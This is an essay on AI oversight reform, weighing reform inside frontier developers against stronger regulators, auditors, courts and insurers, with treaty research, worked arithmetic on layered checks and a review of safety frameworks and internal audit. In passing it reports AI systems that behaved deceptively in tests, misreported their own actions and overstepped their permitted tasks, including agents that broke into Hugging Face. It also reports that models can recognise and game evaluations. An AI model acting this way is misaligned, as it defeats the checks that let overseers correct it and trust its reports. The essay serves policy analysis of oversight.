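# Whether AI oversight reform should target developers alone or the wider institutions around them

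## The question and the bodies involved

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, recounts how such models have, over the past year, found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Many lawmakers, researchers and developers now want better oversight of these companies but disagree about where to focus their efforts.

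Some people want to reform the few largest AI developers, including their safety rules, the teams that check whether managers follow those rules, and the directors who can halt a release. Others want to strengthen the institutions around these companies, namely regulators, auditors, courts and insurers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) take the second view in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They write that rules for a handful of frontier companies may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete" for the wider market and social problems, and that Congress should set up a new expert agency.

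On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself.

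If the company had gone ahead instead, the bodies in the table below might have mattered. The table starts with the staff who made the finding and moves outward.

| Body | How it could learn of the finding | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team: staff who test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour | It makes the finding | Recommend safeguards or a delay |
| Internal audit: a team that checks the company's risk controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks | Its own reviews, or a colleague | Tell the board that managers broke the company's rules |
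| Board of directors | Managers, internal audit or a board committee | Overrule managers, stop the release, dismiss executives |
| Third-party evaluator: an outside organisation that tests models or examines safety practices | Its own tests, if the developer gives access | Warn the developer, and publish if its contract allows |
| Regulator: a public agency that administers a law | Incident reports, whistleblowers, inspections | Whatever its statute permits, from requests for documents to fines and, in some industries, bans |
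| Attorney general: the chief legal officer of a state | Complaints, company reports, the press | Investigate, sue, negotiate conditions |
| Court | Someone brings a case | Order compensation, a penalty or a halt |
| Insurer | Questions to the developer before selling or renewing a policy | Raise the price, attach conditions, refuse cover |
| Legislature | Hearings, the press, reports from agencies | Change the law for the next case |

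### Inside the company

OpenAI has described the inner part of this chain in two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists the ways the company might learn of a possible safety incident: automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge how severe the incident is and notify the right teams. Before a release, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and it commits not to deploy the model if that risk exceeds what it considers acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets out who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A safety framework is a developer's set of published rules,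 such as these, on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

Internal audit is separate from this chain and does not decide on releases. Its staff check whether the people who do decide followed the rules, so it matters that the auditors answer to the board.

The board committee at OpenAI can require extra safeguards and halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. The campaigners still doubt that the committee has much power. It consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that it has its own staff for this work, though it may have some that OpenAI has not disclosed. Kolter is also the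 only director of the controlling nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board.

The decision to deploy a model internally, for use inside the company that developed it, matters as well as the decision to release it. Internal use can begin before a release and continue after a release is cancelled. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during the company's own evaluations, so a power to oversee only releases would have come too late.

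### Outside the company

Outside evaluators could not have stopped OpenAI's launch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observes that these are split between different parties. Independent evaluators can examine a system and warn about it, but the company that builds it decides whether to proceed.

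In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model was good at finding security flaws, and gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of state and international rules, that no government authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

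The federal government did, however, have a way to interrupt a model's use. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models in June after the Commerce Department invoked export controls. CSIS describes the order more narrowly, as one that shut out people who are not US citizens. Officials lifted it within weeks after informal negotiations. The government used export law, which is not a standing rule on when a model is too dangerous to release. Several bills in Congress would create mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law as of November 2026, according to Tam's law-firm survey, *United States*.

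An official also has to hear about a problem before acting on it. Frontier developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those in New York must do so from January 2027. Each statute's definition of an incident determines whether it includes behaviour that staff have seen only in a test. Employees can also go to the authorities themselves. California's law protects those who do from retaliation, while New York's legislators included similar protection in an early draft but removed it.

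Punishment mostly comes after the fact. A developer that publishes a framework in California and then violates it risks a penalty, so a company's own promises can become enforceable. Courts and insurers have less direct influence, since a court can act only after someone sues and an insurer has no say unless the developer wants cover.

### Who is bound and who enforces

This debate often confuses the question of who should bear the duties with the question of who should write the rules, check compliance and enforce them. Someone who says "regulate only the frontier developers" has answered only the first question.

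California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, imposes duties only on developers. Ziosi describes the arrangement as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification takes skill because officials have to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a safety framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. An agency that could not tell a serious framework from a thin one would have to take the companies' claims on trust.

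Few people can do this work, judging by the Carnegie report's list of contributors. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Regulators who hire from the same small pool as the companies gain expertise, but they also run some risk of capture, where a regulator or auditor serves the interests of those it is meant to check.

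New York's RAISE Act also places duties only on developers, but it has already produced work for two public bodies. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services will run it, and large developers must register there and send in regular summaries of the risks from internal use, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. In November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

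Using private bodies to check AI developers does not remove the need for knowledgeable government officials. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA functions only because it is backed by nearly a century of federal securities law and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against safety standards with government approval, also depend on government, since some official has to know enough to grant and withdraw that approval. The developer's own employees can even do some of the checking, an arrangement called delegation.

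Legislators can also extend duties beyond developers. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have bound developers, auditors and operators of large computing clusters. An Illinois law places duties on outside evaluators, who can face penalties of their own.

### Internal and external, deep and broad

Internal reform changes how a developer governs itself: its safety framework, internal audit, board committees and release decisions. External reform changes the bodies around developers, such as regulators, auditors, courts, insurers and legislatures. The labels describe where the change happens, not who brings it about, so outsiders can bring about internal reform. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured part of the authority of OpenAI's board committee as a condition of letting the company restructure.

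The depth of a reform is how far it changes the conduct of those it binds, including how much access and power it gives to those who check them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators, who are third parties with continuing access inside the company, and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. A bank must pay its supervisor and cannot stop paying after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or withdraw a licence. An embedded evaluator with a right to publish has the access but not the secure funding or the enforcement powers. Even a supervisor with full powers may not use them. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

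Breadth is how many kinds of institution a reform changes. A law that binds developers and also creates a capable new agency is therefore broader than one that only binds developers, even if both impose the same duties. A reform can be both broad and deep, or neither. The common assumption that narrow reforms are deep and broad ones shallow rests on a guess about limited money, expertise and political will. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers and mainly require disclosure. Legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluation from both, and also dropped a ban on deploying high-risk models from the RAISE Act.

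"Narrow" causes trouble of its own, because it can mean few institutions, few firms or few risks. A law can be narrow in one way and wide in another:

- SB 53 is narrow on all three counts, at least in the duties it imposes. It binds only developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with the heaviest duties on companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The harms it addresses are catastrophes, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
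- SB 1047 would have reached more kinds of institution, but only around very expensive models.
- The European Union's rules for the most capable models fall on their providers alone, yet they start at 10²⁵ operations and extend to risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

According to CSIS, public estimates in May 2026 put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These counts rely on outsiders' guesses about training and quickly go out of date. California's revenue test is a small element of entity-based regulation, in which rules apply because of a feature of the company, regardless of what its model can do.

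### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
- **November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **May 2024:** Developers sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts the AI Act.
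- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; President Trump orders a review of state AI laws.
- **January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect; the Justice Department forms a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.
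- **April 2026:** Anthropic restricts access to Mythos.
- **June 2026:** Two members of Congress release a draft federal AI bill; the Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's newest models.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra; six companies sign a voluntary White House accord on safety controls.
- **November 2026:** New York announces its AI enforcement unit; California publishes recommendations for further AI safety laws, as reported by Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.
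- **3 December 2026:** Federal officials and the accord's signatories set its first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

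## Arguments for narrow, deep reform and for broad, shallow reform

Both sides start from the shortage of officials who understand how companies build the most capable models. Advocates of narrow reform conclude that governments should focus their limited expertise on a handful of firms, while advocates of broad reform would rather build institutions that can gather information independently.

### The case for a few companies

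Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies based on how much they spend. They wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on computing.

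The main advantage of such a high threshold is that it demands less of officials' attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan think officials would be short of time and technical skill even with unlimited money, and that a law covering many more firms would spread them too thin. The high threshold would also spare start-ups the burden of regulation. And a legislator who knows little about machine learning can follow a company's budget more easily than changes in how it trains its models.

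The usual alternative is to regulate any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of how this goes wrong is OpenAI's o1, released in the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and the model did even better with more computing time per question. A threshold on training computation does not count that extra time. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

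Training computation is also hard to count. Officials would have to decide whether to include the computation used to produce synthetic training data or used in a run that failed and had to restart, and how to treat a small model whose design came from a larger, regulated one. Two states could decide differently, so that a model fell under one state's law but not the other's. Developers would have a reason to count in whichever way kept them below the threshold.

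Legislators could try to avoid proxies by regulating models only once they show dangerous behaviour, but this would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

Rules on how people use AI do little about a model that learns to deceive during training, because a bank or hospital that uses it has little chance of noticing the deception, let alone fixing it. Such rules also apply to a great many businesses. Until March 2025, Texas legislators were considering HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Their reading is hostile, and they acknowledge that a court might have rejected it as absurd.

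Their most persuasive point is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a training method. An insider could sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish an internal check. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a skilled autonomous agent that has no information about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has access to secret data on them. Each might pass its own tests, but using them together would be dangerous. A rule about the properties of models would miss all these dangers. It could also miss much of the risk from internal deployment, because that risk depends on which staff and other systems work with the model.

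For this reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a developer to a bank rather than a drug company. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next. They would also accept a mixed approach in which a computation threshold brings a company under the law but the duties then cover the company's conduct as a whole. They call this a sensible intermediate step, and California's SB 53, which has a computation threshold and a revenue test, comes fairly close to it.

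This does not settle how deep the rules should go. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options ranging from regular disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to oversight as constant as that of a nuclear power plant, but they endorse none of them. They also do not argue against strong outside institutions. Their argument supports narrow reform only if one also believes that developers can do most of the checking themselves.

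Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that the public relies on large developers to find out what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. They allow that this reliance may be disturbing, but they expect it to last for the foreseeable future, even if regulation becomes robust and independent auditing grows far beyond its current capacity. Someone who favours narrow reform will say that if the knowledge is going to stay inside the companies, reform has to happen there. One could just as naturally conclude that reform should change the public's reliance on them.

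### The case for the institutions around them

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants to change legal infrastructure, the institutions and processes that produce rules and put them into effect. Regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against published science, but they cannot do that with a frontier model. Academic researchers cannot afford to train such models, and developers own the records of how millions of people use them. Governments therefore know mostly what developers have chosen to disclose.

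Hadfield's first remedy is a national register of frontier models, which she proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data they had used, where the data came from, what tests they had run and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. Hadfield intends this to be a shallow demand on developers, who would not have to pass any test or meet any standard.

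The register would depend on buyers to help enforce it. A business that paid for an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as an employer does for failing to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Foreign developers would therefore have to register if they wanted to sell. Officials could also suspend a registration, and businesses would then have to stop using the model. American officials had no such mechanism when they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The register would need software that lets buyers confirm a model's status continuously, perhaps each time their systems call it, but Hadfield leaves the design open.

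Hadfield proposes a second register for AI agents, meaning systems that take a general instruction and then act for long periods without supervision. If an agent orders goods and nobody pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. Companies already have to register an address where others can serve legal papers on them, and Hadfield would similarly tie each agent to an accountable person or business. She also thinks the law may one day let agents own property and be sued themselves, which would make registration even more necessary.

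Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is for regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Several licensed private regulators, similar to independent verification organisations, would compete to work out the tests and procedures that achieve it, and every developer would have to hire one. If a private regulator's methods failed to deliver the outcome, the government could take away its licence, and its clients could move to a competitor. FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulator, is a partial precedent, but it has no competitors, so it is hard to imagine the government suspending it.

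Rosenbacke and colleagues would spread the work even more widely. They want several partly independent centres of control, each able to act without waiting for the others, because no single party controls the whole chain from chips and models to the hospitals and banks that use them. For example, a legislature can attach conditions to military budgets, a pension fund can vote its shares, and a hospital can refuse to buy. All of them would ask a developer the same three questions: who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

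Their starting point is much narrower. One developer, acting alone, would publish who holds each power to stop a model and how long it takes to build and to check each new generation. They defend starting this way with a list of fifty older mechanisms, including juries, quarantine and product recalls, and report that almost all of them began as a single rule at a single point. The list is weak evidence because they picked the examples themselves and favoured familiar ones, so attempts that started small and then died out are unlikely to appear. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, the kind of product their proposals would create demand for.

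Reform inside a single company cannot catch risks that are shared across companies. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares today's AI oversight to bank regulation before 2008, when regulators examined individual banks and missed risks that were building up across all of them. If an attacker finds a way past the safeguards on one developer's agents, the same method may work on similar agents at other companies before their reviews catch it. Mehta proposes that developers report such findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to specialist teams with plans already in place. The two American agencies suggested for this role cannot require such reports, so the scheme would have to begin as a voluntary pilot.

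### What treaty research says about breadth and depth

Scholars of treaties have long discussed the idea that broader agreements are shallower. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that agreements which start with a few committed countries end up deeper than those which start with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with a simplified example. Eleven countries share a body of water and are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. Those that join an agreement vote on a single limit for all members, and the limit preferred by the middle country wins. If all eleven join, that is the sixth country's limit, but if only the five most willing join, it is the third's, which is much stricter. The practical advice is to begin with the most willing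 countries and admit others as they become more willing.

Gilligan thinks the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every member must adopt the same limit. Many treaties don't require this. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases both allowed members different levels of emissions. In Gilligan's model, one country proposes a separate target for each country it invites, and the proposal fails unless all of them accept. A reluctant country can then join with an easy target without loosening anyone else's, and the trade-off between breadth and depth disappears. Broader agreements can even be deeper, because each country will cut more when more of the others are cutting too.

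Later evidence is mixed. Gilligan had pointed out that the founders of the GATT, the trade agreement of 1947, invited many countries and excluded none for being too protectionist. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that both the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade between members most when they had the fewest members. This counts against Gilligan's argument, though countries that joined late may have had less to gain. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the dilemma too simple, since depth has several dimensions and a treaty can be demanding in one and lax in another.

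How much of this applies to AI oversight depends on who the parties are. A regulator, a court and an insurer do not vote on a common policy. A court can order compensation whatever insurers think, and an inspector keeps its powers even if an insurer is timid. Gilligan's objection is therefore stronger for institutions, because their tasks already differ. The voting problem returns if a legislature puts everything into one bill, because each additional institution brings its own opponents, and they can all bargain over the same text.

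Treaty research applies most directly to agreements among developers. Each company can refuse to sign, so a common standard has to suit the least willing company whose signature the others need. A developer that doesn't sign still benefits from the others' caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a solution from treaty law. Their proposed contract, which would let an outsider halt training or release, would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed it.

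The argument about cost also applies to institutions. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes a choice between two kinds of waste. A uniform agreement makes no allowance for countries that find it much harder to comply, while a set of tailored agreements takes more work to negotiate. Broad reform of AI oversight means tailoring, with separate laws, staff and budgets for agencies, courts and auditors. If broader reform does turn out to be shallower, the likely reason is a shortage of money and skilled people.

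### A worked example of layered checks

The table uses invented numbers to show when it is better to spread a limited budget. The earlier rows assume that any one check can stop a dangerous failure by itself and that the checks are independent, so a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others will miss. The chance that a failure gets past every check is then the product of their individual chances of missing it. The last two rows assume instead that someone has to detect the failure, someone has to verify it and someone has to impose a penalty. If any step fails, nothing happens to the developer.

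| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One strong check that catches 60% of failures | 1 − 0.4 | 60% caught |
| Three independent checks that catch 20% each | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 49% caught |
| Three independent checks that catch 35% each | 1 − 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 | 73% caught |
| Detection works 90% of the time, verification 20%, penalties 20% | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% penalised |
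| Each of the three steps works 50% of the time | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 13% penalised |

If a check with a third of the budget catches a third as many failures, one strong check catches more than three weaker ones combined. But the first few inspectors usually find the obvious problems and later ones find less, so a check with a third of the budget may well catch more than a third as many. Three checks match the strong one once each catches about 26% of failures, and they are clearly better at 35%. So the choice depends on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured for AI oversight.

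The chain of steps is a stronger argument for spreading reform. The even version in the table has a slightly larger total, since its three rates add up to 1.5 and the lopsided version's add up to 1.3. But dividing 1.3 evenly among the steps still gives an overall rate of 8%, more than double the lopsided version's. Mehta makes the same point without numbers, arguing that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it and that people have put much more work into discovery.

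These sums overstate the benefit of the broad approach because they assume the three checks are independent. Suppose one of the three 35% checks is the developer's own safety team and the other two are outsiders who work from the company's records. If the company passes on only the failures its team has already found, the outsiders detect nothing new and the total stays at 35%, though they might still be useful for verifying and penalising failures.

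In a milder and more realistic case, the outsiders can see the records they need for half of all failures. All three checks work on that half and catch 73% of it, while only the safety team works on the other half and catches 35%. The overall rate is 54%, which is worse than the single strong check. The outsiders would have to see the records for about two-thirds of failures before the three checks matched it. An internal reform that raised the visible share from half to nine-tenths would lift the total to 69%, without making any of the checkers more skilful. On these numbers, the outside bodies need better record-keeping and access inside the company to be worth funding.

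Mehta notes that external evaluators, including governments' own AI safety institutes, often get more restricted access than a developer's internal testers. In Mehta's draft scoring system, an hour of testing through an ordinary public interface counts one-fifth as much as an hour with full access, though the weights are placeholders. Hadfield's register would also depend on developers, who would fill in the forms. She would punish false or incomplete disclosure, but somebody would first have to notice it. Whistleblowers, injured customers and the victims of a break-in matter so much because they have information that no manager had to approve for release.

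Checks can also fail together because they use the same methods. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran until the test ended. A second laboratory using the same test would have got the same false result. Frontier models can also sometimes recognise a test, and they may learn to do well on it without being told to. Gasser and colleagues want several evaluators with different incentives. Different sources of evidence would help too, and courts and insurers have an advantage here because they see lawsuits and claims that arise after a product is in use.

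### Objections and replies

Broad reform is slow, while a developer can change its own rules in days. Hadfield and her co-authors proposed their register in July 2023, and in February 2026 she wrote that the United States still had no registration requirement specific to AI. She replies that private regulators, once they exist, could revise their tests faster than a government agency, and that a register can start with simple disclosure and grow. Toner and Fist reached a similar view after workshops that two Washington think tanks held in the summer of 2023. Because agencies then had too little capacity to enforce detailed safety rules, the two suggested starting with rules that give the government better information. Toner was on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit at the time, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft gave technical advice.

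That reply is good on how fast the institutions would work but weak on how long they would take to create. Companies can also be slow to act internally, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Managers who can make a change in a week can also reverse it just as quickly.

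Narrow reform looks politically easier because most businesses have nothing to fear from it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's account of the Texas bill shows how quickly a law on uses of AI reaches employers, banks and insurers, each with a reason to object. Yet legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation even from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which bind only developers, so restricting these laws to a few firms did not make them deep. It may even have concentrated the opposition in wealthy companies with a direct interest in the outcome, though two laws are limited evidence.

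Reformers could begin narrowly and widen later, as Downs and colleagues recommend for treaties. Chacha and Nussipov offer some support for this in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*. They argue that breadth limits depth when a large group of countries negotiates its first trade deal, but they expect this conflict to disappear in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models treaties that begin with a small coalition and gain members over time, and contrasts narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that do not. The analogy with AI is weak in one respect, because a country that joins a treaty late wants to join, whereas a company that a legislature adds to a statute usually does not want to be covered and may have hired lobbyists by then.

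Both camps worry about regulatory capture, since an agency that oversees five to ten firms would depend on them for information and recruits. Hadfield thinks private regulators with their own income and experts would probably be no easier to capture than a public agency, and perhaps harder. But under her scheme, the developer chooses its regulator and pays it. She accepts that this gives private regulators a reason to be lenient with their clients, and relies on the threat of losing their licence to restrain them. The government can make that threat only if it can tell when a private regulator has become too lenient, so its shortage of expertise would also hamper its oversight of private regulators.

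The small number of developers makes this worse, because a private regulator with two or three clients loses a large part of its income if one leaves. For the supervisors they propose, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that all developers pay into a common fund and an independent body distribute the money. Researchers have found that who pays the inspector also makes a measurable difference in audits of company accounts and factory pollution.

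Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Toner and Fist compare this to American banking, where banks must report transactions above $10,000 and customers split large payments into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the industry is so small that everyone would notice if a frontier developer split its research budget among subsidiaries. This is convincing for today's frontier firms, but it does not help if developers that spend less acquire dangerous capabilities later. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the biggest spenders might then be inadequate, though still necessary, and that they have no "very good answer" for everyone else. They suggest spending heavily to make power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack.

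A duty on buyers would close part of that gap, because it applies no matter who developed the product. It would close less of the gap for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hadfield does not settle whether a business that downloads such a model for its own use should have to check a register. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. A criminal who runs a downloaded model at home would escape both kinds of reform.

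The remaining objection to breadth is that it dilutes effort. If ten bodies each hire two people who half understand the technology, developers may find all ten easy to satisfy. Advocates of breadth can answer that the bodies do not all compete for the same staff, since an attorney general needs investigators and litigators, and an insurer pays its own analysts. Advocates can also argue that concentrated effort leaves most of the harm unaddressed. Toner and Fist favour some regulation of frontier developers but warn that it would deal with only a small fraction of the problems AI causes, since discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs do not come mainly from the most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would not dispute that, as their proposal covers only frontier risks and leaves room for other laws.

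But the answer about staff fails for people who can read a frontier model's test results and tell whether the results are any good, because every institution needs them and there are few. Where the next five should go depends partly on how many each institution already has. A developer that employs fifty will probably learn little more from five extra, while a public body that has none could learn a great deal from its first five, if they can get the records.

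## Safety frameworks and internal audit at AI companies

Experts at frontier developers work under rules that the developers wrote. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later used these documents as a foundation for their own rules, so an internal reform at one company also changed institutions outside it.

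### From threshold to signature

A safety framework starts with thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. Staff test whether a model has reached any of them. If it has, the company adds safeguards. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few specialists able to develop a new type. The third threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets. Anthropic would consider the fourth, which concerns research, crossed if its models could replace all of its research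 scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubled the pace of AI progress.

For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. These include classifiers (programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content) and continual testing for ways around them. The company publishes its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every public model, but internal models only if they pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. If such an internal model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising the risk to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model in the meantime.

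The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the Risk Report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board then receives the report, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

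OpenAI went through the same steps with its Astra model in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In August, OpenAI said Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the Critical definition. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

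OpenAI has since tightened the steps before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. This partly covers internal deployment. The document is less clear about who signs off on these reviews. It states that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, so some reviews could apparently end below that group.

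### What internal audit would add

The people who make decisions under a company's safety framework are poorly placed to check them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Staff can report to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one director, but these arrangements depend on somebody complaining.

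*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers set up an internal audit team that reports to the board. The idea comes from the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line makes the product and is responsible for managing its risks, the second gives the first expert help and challenges it, and the third is internal audit. At a frontier developer, the first line could be the researchers who train a model and the second the safety staff who test it. The auditors would then check whether the safety staff ran the tests that the company's safety framework requires and whether managers acted on the results.

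According to Schuett, internal auditors could find practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk than managers do, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These links are correlations, and may arise because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. He also warns that internal audit slows work, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it.

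Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turned the proposal into four design choices.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what auditors check | The model itself; the systems around it, such as access controls and incident response; governance, such as board oversight and release decisions | Checks on models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest |
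| Sourcing: who does the work | Employees; a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists; an outside provider | Outsiders are more independent, but more people then see the company's secrets |
| Frequency | Yearly; half-yearly or quarterly; when a need arises; continuous | Frequent checks stay relevant but take up the time of developers and safety staff |
| Access | Policies and organisation charts; internal reports; interviews and incident records; test results, logs and code | Technical access makes the findings more reliable and leaks more likely |

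Gomez and colleagues favour mixed sourcing because an in-house chief auditor can see the most sensitive material and pass on only what each specialist needs. They would also check different things at different intervals. By the figure they use, a developer releases a major model about every 110 days, so three releases could occur between yearly audits. Yearly audits would be far too infrequent for testing a model's abilities but might be tolerable for checking who can overrule the safety team, since such arrangements change less often.

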